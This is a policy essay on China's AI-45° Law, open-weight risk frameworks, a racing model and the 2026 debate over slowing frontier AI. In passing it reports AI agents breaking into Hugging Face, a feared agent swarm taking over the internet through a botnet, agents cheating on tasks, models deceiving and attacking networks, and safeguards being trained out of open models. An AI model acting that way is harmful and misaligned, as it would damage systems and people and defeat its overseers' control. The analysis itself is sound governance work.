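Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, two years after Zhou presented the law there. In an assessment of the conference for DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that China's leaders want people and intelligent machines to work together, provided AI stays firmly under human control. She notes that the speech contains Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general.

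It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati notes that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech shows that the leadership worries about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do, although Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. The foreign ministry repeated that distinction and the call for equal emphasis on development and security in September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

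Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributes the change of tone to the progress of Chinese models. When these lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Officials became more concerned as Chinese models approached the frontier. If she is right, official attention to safety has risen with capability, much as Zhou would want. But Lu writes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

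None of the five specialists mentions the law, and it is quite different from Xi's condition that humans keep control of AI. Zhou allows safety to fall behind capability for a short time. Xi's condition is more like a red line. A government that insisted on human control could hardly let AI escape it even briefly, because it might not regain control.

### Who uses the law

The clearest users of the law are Shanghai AI Lab's own researchers, who cite it in the position paper on verified safety margins, the report on SafeWork-R1 and the 2025 risk evaluation. The lab also hosts its risk framework at a web address that includes "ai45". *Physical AI*, a monograph of October 2026, extends the principle to robots and other machines. The lab's Physical Intelligence Team wrote it, so it doesn't show that the idea has spread to another institution.

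The main source on use outside the laboratory is Xinhua Silk Road, a state media outlet, and its claims have not been independently confirmed. It reports that by August 2025 nearly one hundred models, from fields including manufacturing, finance, media and education, had gone through the laboratory's testing platform. It also says that 200 or more "key enterprises" in Shanghai received safety training. The laboratory had led the creation of a national centre for evaluating medical AI, working with more than 30 Shanghai hospitals. The centre had completed evaluations of 17 institutions, covering 36 kinds of medical task.

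These services could do a lot of good, but a hospital does not follow the law just by having its model tested. The hospital presumably wants to know whether the model gives sound medical advice. To follow the law, it would have to compare the model's safety with its capability over several versions and act if safety fell behind. Xinhua does not report that any client has done this.

Xinhua writes that the law and related ideas "sparked positive responses in the international community", but it names no foreign organisation that adopted them. Its evidence of foreign interest is mostly two talks, Zhou's in Venice and Lu Chaochao's in Singapore, the second as part of a panel on the range of AI risks. The one outside scholar it quotes, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, praises the laboratory's public services and not the law.

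Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University describes the Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 risk report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name them. Zhou does have standing abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on the steering committee for an international statement of research priorities, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The members served as individuals, and Zhou's seat is not evidence that the others endorse his law.

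### Whether the law binds anyone

The law binds nobody. It has no legal force, and neither the position paper nor Zhou's speech asks companies to sign anything.

Like the AI-45° Law, TC260's framework is not binding, but it can influence companies in ways the law can't. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. OhmyNews describes how its contents can pass into national standards, then into detailed rules for each industry and finally into companies' own procedures. Li says the evaluation system combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. A Chinese company therefore has good reason to read the framework closely, and much less reason to measure how far its safety and capability are from advancing together.

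Chinese companies have also made safety promises. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the laboratory joined Tsinghua University and two government research institutes in releasing a set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The commitments are voluntary, according to 安全内参, a Chinese cybersecurity news site that published the text. Companies that sign agree to put a named leader in charge of safety, set risk limits they will not exceed, and test their models before release by attacking them. The commitments add work on frontier risks and international cooperation to a set that a Chinese industry alliance issued in December 2024. A company could keep all the 2025 commitments while its models' capability grew much faster than their safety.

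No Chinese developer appears to have publicly adopted either the law or the laboratory's risk framework of July 2025 as its own policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies and listed published safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

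Both lists cover what companies have published, and a company may also have unpublished internal rules. Companies also seemed to be doing more about safety in 2026. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from cheating on their tasks, and that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

Spending would measure commitment more directly, but no Chinese developer appears to publish how much it spends on safety. Zhou's claim that safety receives 1 percent of investment therefore cannot be checked for any Chinese company. The laboratory could start by publishing its own figure, since it both trains models and does safety research.

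### A framework for open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest a Chinese developer has come to taking up the laboratory's ideas. It sets out how to manage the risks of powerful models that anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues come from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. They wrote the document as a companion to version 2.0 of the laboratory's risk framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026.

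The new framework takes its red and yellow lines from version 2.0 and sorts models into the same three zones. It also keeps the analysis of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. To these it adds societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors "together outpace" what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders but not in one that doesn't.

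Open models need different treatment because once people have the weights, the developer can no longer check users, block requests or withdraw the model. Anyone with modest skills can train the safeguards out of a model, and a skilled team can then publish the altered version for others to use. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples restored dangerous knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

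They conclude that developers should measure what a well-equipped attacker could get out of an open model after retraining it, and should set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. For instance, if a closed model counted as dangerous at 60 points on a test of biological skill, an open one might count as dangerous at 45.

The instructions for each zone change accordingly:

| Zone | What the developer of an open-weight model should do |
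|---|---|
| Green | Release the weights in full, provided that even versions without safeguards would pose an acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or only to approved users, or offer the model online while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is an example of a staged release. Approved security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

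Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. That is debatable, because a developer can shut down a closed model that starts to misbehave, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one, as they stress when discussing misuse. They say they will add loss of control if new evidence calls for it.

The document never names the AI-45° Law, but it is indirectly connected to it, because its red and yellow lines trace back through the laboratory's framework to the diagram in the 2024 position paper. By November 2026 the red and yellow lines had been kept through two rounds of revision and had reached a commercial developer, but the 45° line between safety and capability no longer appeared.

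Some of the content is still relevant to the law. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives some of the most durable protection, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. That supports the law's assumption that developers can add safety without giving up capability. The framework also compares rates of progress, as Zhou does. Its question is whether society's defences can spread faster than open models improve, whereas Zhou's graph shows only the model.

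Open models also make the graph harder to use. Suppose a model scores 80 for both capability and safety at release, which puts it on the line. A week later, someone publishes a version with the safeguards removed, and its safety score is 15. The developer has done nothing since the release, so it is unclear which score should count. Tse and colleagues would use the lower one, because developers should plan for the worst version that others can make.

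Zhou's allowance for short-term departures from the 45° line also helps little with open models. A company with a closed model can let safety fall behind for a few months and then fix it for every user at once. If Z.AI released an open model with weak safeguards, it could publish a safer version later, but anyone who preferred the original could keep running it.

The framework only makes recommendations, so Z.AI does not have to do any of this. GLM-5.3's staged release came three months before the framework appeared. Still, Z.AI will find it harder to justify ignoring advice it helped write, and outsiders can now compare each new GLM release with what Z.AI's own staff recommended.

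## Whether the law licenses continued racing

The AI-45° Law is voluntary, so any harm it does will probably come from developers using it as an excuse to keep racing. Racing means speeding up capability work at the expense of safety, for fear that a rival will develop the technology first. A developer in a race would welcome a principle that let it continue while talking about balance, and a critic could argue that Zhou's law is such a principle.

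That argument is an interpretation of what Zhou and his colleagues wrote. Some of the critics quoted below make parts of it, but they were writing about American companies' promises to slow down, not about the law.

### The argument in four steps

1. The law sets no upper limit on capability. Any system is acceptable, however powerful, if it is safe enough to match.
2. Zhou treats a long stay above the 45° line as a fault, so a developer can be too safe.
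3. Outsiders cannot check where a developer stands, because nobody has agreed on units or tests for the two axes.
4. Any developer can therefore claim to be near the line and press on.

The claim about capability is true of the 2024 paper, in which Yang and colleagues offer a roadmap to AGI but name no level of general ability at which developers should stop. The laboratory's later framework partly answers the objection, since under it developers should suspend work on a red-zone model, its release, or both. A developer with such a model cannot cite the 45° line as a reason to continue. But the suspension ends once the safeguards are adequate, so the framework can delay a capability but never rules it out.

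OpenAI has proposed something closer to a true ceiling on capability, which has no counterpart in Zhou's law. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The complaint about too much safety matters less for now, because Zhou and his colleagues place AI far below the 45° line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledges a downside to caution. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, and that building it too fast is reckless. Unlike Zhou, he proposes no limit on how far safety may get ahead of capability.

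A more serious problem is that compliance with the law is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's six-week training delay, asks how anyone outside the company would know the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A developer's position relative to the 45° line is even harder to check than a date, since two honest testers could disagree about it.

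Outsiders can do some of the checking. The Shanghai laboratory, Concordia AI and Gray Swan test other companies' models. Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given these evaluators everything they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, an evaluator could not place a company on Zhou's graph until somebody had chosen the tests.

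The law, as Yang and colleagues explain it, does not support the conclusion that any developer may press on. They write that safety is "lagging far behind" capability. A developer that cites the law has to accept this claim or show why it is itself an exception. If it accepts the claim, the law requires it to change course.

In practice, though, the developer would judge its own compliance. Karpf makes this objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to slow the race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. His doubt applies more strongly to the law, which has no provision for anyone else to police it.

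### Slower capability or faster safety

If safety is far behind and has to catch up, capability must slow down, safety must speed up, or both. Suppose a developer scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, and gains eight points in capability and two in safety each year. At those rates, the 30-point gap grows by six points a year.

- If it stops capability work and puts all ten points into safety, it reaches the line in three years.
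- If capability keeps growing at eight points a year, it will stand at 104 after three years. Safety must then rise by 54 points in the same time, or 18 a year, which is nine times the present rate.
- If it divides its effort equally, both scores rise by five points a year. It never reaches the line, although it satisfies the wording that asks only for equal rates.

The last course still slows capability growth from eight points a year to five. Even the mildest version of the law slows a developer down unless it can find extra resources for safety.

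Zhou and his colleagues call for faster progress on safety. Yang and colleagues propose a "proactive, unified, and scalable approach to AI safety", and their governance measures do not include slowing, capping or pausing developers' capability work. Zhou also asked for a better balance of investment, which could slow capability work if the money and computing power came out of capability budgets, but the reports of his speeches do not record him asking for that shift.

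Yang and colleagues also treat safety partly as a way to get more AI into use, which points away from a slowdown. They warn that the imbalance between capability and safety could undermine public trust and limit the adoption of AI, and they complain that guardrails added afterwards often make systems less flexible and usable.

It is a reasonable choice if safety research can move fast enough. In the example it would have to move nine times faster, and the paper gives no estimate of how fast it could move. Yang and colleagues also do not explain what a developer should do if safety research cannot keep up. Taken literally, the law would then require holding capability back, but they do not draw that conclusion.

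Amodei began from nearly the same diagnosis and concluded in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow capability so that prevention could keep up. He described his aim as building AI "at a balanced rate". The phrase would fit Zhou's law, whose Chinese name includes the word "balance", but Amodei used it to argue for a slower pace.

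### The tug of war and the mountain

Zhou discussed the relation between safety and capability in an interview at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which 范 and 江 (2026) reported for the Shanghai news site The Paper in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* ("Zhou Bowen: China shows a major power's sense of responsibility in global AI governance"). He said that people used to think of development and safety as a tug of war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. With each step up, climbers have to make sure that the ground beneath them is safe. They must not ignore the risks to reach the summit or stand still for the sake of safety.

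Zhou rejected the image of a tug of war, in which one side gains only what the other loses, and so restated the law's assumption that a developer can have more of both safety and capability. In his mountain metaphor, reaching the summit is also the goal. He gave the interview while launching a new platform for scientific discovery, part of a laboratory programme named after Mount Everest.

The climbing image is stricter than the 45° line in one respect. Zhou's original wording let safety fall behind for a short time, but a climber who puts weight on a loose rock may not get a second chance. If every step has to be safe before the next, a developer could not release a dangerous model and fix it three months later. This is close to Sun and colleagues' rule that each upgrade must stay within a verified safety margin.

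In Zhou's comparison, a climber who stops to fix a rope is still climbing, and Anthropic's postponement of a training run to improve its security would count as the same kind of pause. An open-ended halt would count as standing still. The comparison is harder to apply to a developer who looks for a safe next step for a year and does not find one. Real climbers sometimes turn back, and some mountains have no safe route with the equipment available, but the comparison, as The Paper reports it, covers neither possibility.

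The 45° graph supports a pause more than Zhou does. If a developer below the line stops capability work and continues safety research, it moves straight up, towards the line. Zhou's upper limit would count against the pause only after safety had caught up with capability, which takes three years in the invented example.

Two other remarks in the interview support different conclusions. Zhou compared the risk from AI as a thinking agent to a tiger cub, which looks sweet when small but may turn on people once it grows. This is an argument for having safeguards ready early. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had predicted in 2015–2016 that radiologists would be out of work within five years, and had recently admitted his mistake. Zhou said Hinton had overestimated how fast the technology would advance and underestimated how closely it is tied to social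 institutions. Zhou concluded that even the best experts misjudge these things, so society needs governance. Someone else could conclude that forecasts of danger are too unreliable to justify stopping.

### A simple model of a race

AI developers have rivals, so one that slows down to be careful may lose the race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

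Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has some skill, c, and chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

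Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to overtake if:

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most care the leader can take without losing the race is therefore Δ/e, or complete care if Δ/e is at least 1.

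With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At full enmity, the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take complete care. The teams' skills are the same in all three cases, and only how much each team minds losing changes.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Publishing capability scores without safety scores could therefore make a race worse, which is a reason for any public version of Zhou's graph to show both.

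This very simple model has one finish line and one winner, and each team chooses its level of care once. Actual developers release a series of AI models and can change their level of care after each one. They also earn money along the way, which gives them reasons to take risks other than reaching transformative AI first.

### What a shared 45° rule would change

Suppose the AI at the finish line would score 90 for capability, and a safety score can be read as the percentage chance of avoiding disaster. Both assumptions are generous, given the trouble with units. A 45° rule would then require a safety score of 90, or care of 0.9 in the model. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the results are:

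| Case | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both teams keep to the rule | Leader | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Only the leader keeps to it | Follower | 31% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

If both teams keep to the rule, both are better off. They give up the same amount of speed, so the leader still wins, and the winner is far more careful. Neither team could safely be that careful alone.

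In the last row, the follower claims a care level of 0.9 but secretly uses 0.69, which is just enough to win. This raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.69, so it has a strong reason to cheat if nobody can check. The leader ends up slightly worse off than with no rule. A leader that expects to be cheated will return to a care level of 0.4. Without verification, the risk in this model is therefore still 60 percent, as in the first row, even though both teams now claim to be on the 45° line.

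Inspectors who could reliably measure each team's care would remove the temptation to skimp on safety, provided that a team caught doing so could no longer win. They would have to inspect the work before the race ended, since a penalty after a disaster would deter nobody.

Even a verified rule leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, which a rule based on acceptable risk might not permit. It also binds only the teams that join. Suppose a third team, with the same enmity and a skill 0.3 below the leader's, stays outside. It could win with a care level just under 0.6, and would prefer that to letting the leader win. The chance of disaster would then be slightly more than 40 percent. A rule that covered only American companies, or only Chinese ones, would leave room for such a team.

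The rule also preserves the order of the teams, so the follower is better off than before but has agreed to lose the race. A government that cared mainly about overtaking its rival might refuse the bargain for that reason, and the 2026 argument over pace was partly about this.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Less than two weeks after Zhou's mountain interview in mid-July, more than 1,200 people who worked on AI at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build a plan for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Appealing to the government makes sense in the race model, because a company that slows down alone may lose.

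Observers immediately asked whether China would slow down too. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that the country had spent the year closing the gap with America, building a rival governance body and backing open-source models.

Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in his essay of 12 September. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because companies were using it to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

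Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

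Altman agreed, and OpenAI paused some of its internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release would reduce misuse but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

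In November Amodei turned the idea into five principles for legislation. One would have regulators block the training or release of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay proposes no values for them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Of the proposals made in the dispute, it comes closest to an enforceable 45° rule. It leaves open how much safety matches a given capability, as Zhou's law does, but it provides for enforcement and sets no upper limit on safety.

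### The Chinese replies

Chinese state media attacked the September essay within two days. In an editorial quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily called the American executives' position a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win friendly policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

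The foreign ministry was more measured. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the next day, according to ETV Bharat, he said the speed of AI made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep the technology under control. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role.

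These replies object to who would make the rules and whom they would exclude. None of the quoted passages claims that safety is keeping up with capability. China Daily called for cooperation with America where neither country could manage the consequences alone. On the day the editorial appeared, China's standards committee issued a framework that warned of recursive self-improvement, as Amodei had.

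Along with his plan for pacing, Amodei recommended tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which also gave those replying something specific to object to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake America and its allies.

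The race model is consistent with both positions. The leader's care is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so a larger lead increases safety, and export controls are one way to enlarge the lead. Lower enmity also increases safety, and China Daily made a similar point when it warned that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes cooperation harder. But enlarging the lead can also raise enmity, which can cancel the gain. If export controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's care stays at 0.4.

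China has slowed AI by regulating its release. In 2023, according to CNA, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI, then released many of those chatbots after the rules took effect that August. The delay did not apply to training. Since early 2026 the government has been pushing companies in every industry to adopt AI while drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents. It has not proposed embedded evaluators.

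### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown or pause consider it unfair, unverifiable or unnecessary, and few of them hold all three views.

The charge of unfairness is that the leaders want to freeze the race while they are ahead. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's statements about China "hostile" and "groundless". Amodei's essay gives the charge some support, because he writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. A shared rule also leaves the leader in front in the race model. A fair agreement would have to offer the follower something besides a lower risk of disaster, such as access to the leader's safety techniques or a share of the benefits. Zhou's 2024 proposal that countries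 share safety technology would help.

Doubts about verification come from both America and China. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai examines Anthropic's earlier proposal for a conditional pause. Frontier laboratories in several countries, including America and China, would have to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Tech Trenches more cynically calls the proposal a promise that Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse.

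He makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Under the law, a developer could likewise choose whether to count a project that makes a model better at following complicated instructions as safety or capability work. Amodei accepts that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and by November he wanted compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

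Donald Trump considers a slowdown unnecessary. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him complaining that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to CNA, Chinese policymakers take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but they generally regard AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. A developer in either country could therefore cite its government's position as a reason not to slow down.

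In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He still rejects a full stop, partly because an authoritarian state might reach those levels first.

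Mowshowitz finds this evasive. He thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make that worry manageable, and he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The same question is worth putting to Zhou, because if everyone stopped together, no rival could take the lead, and the only remaining objection would be the lack of progress.
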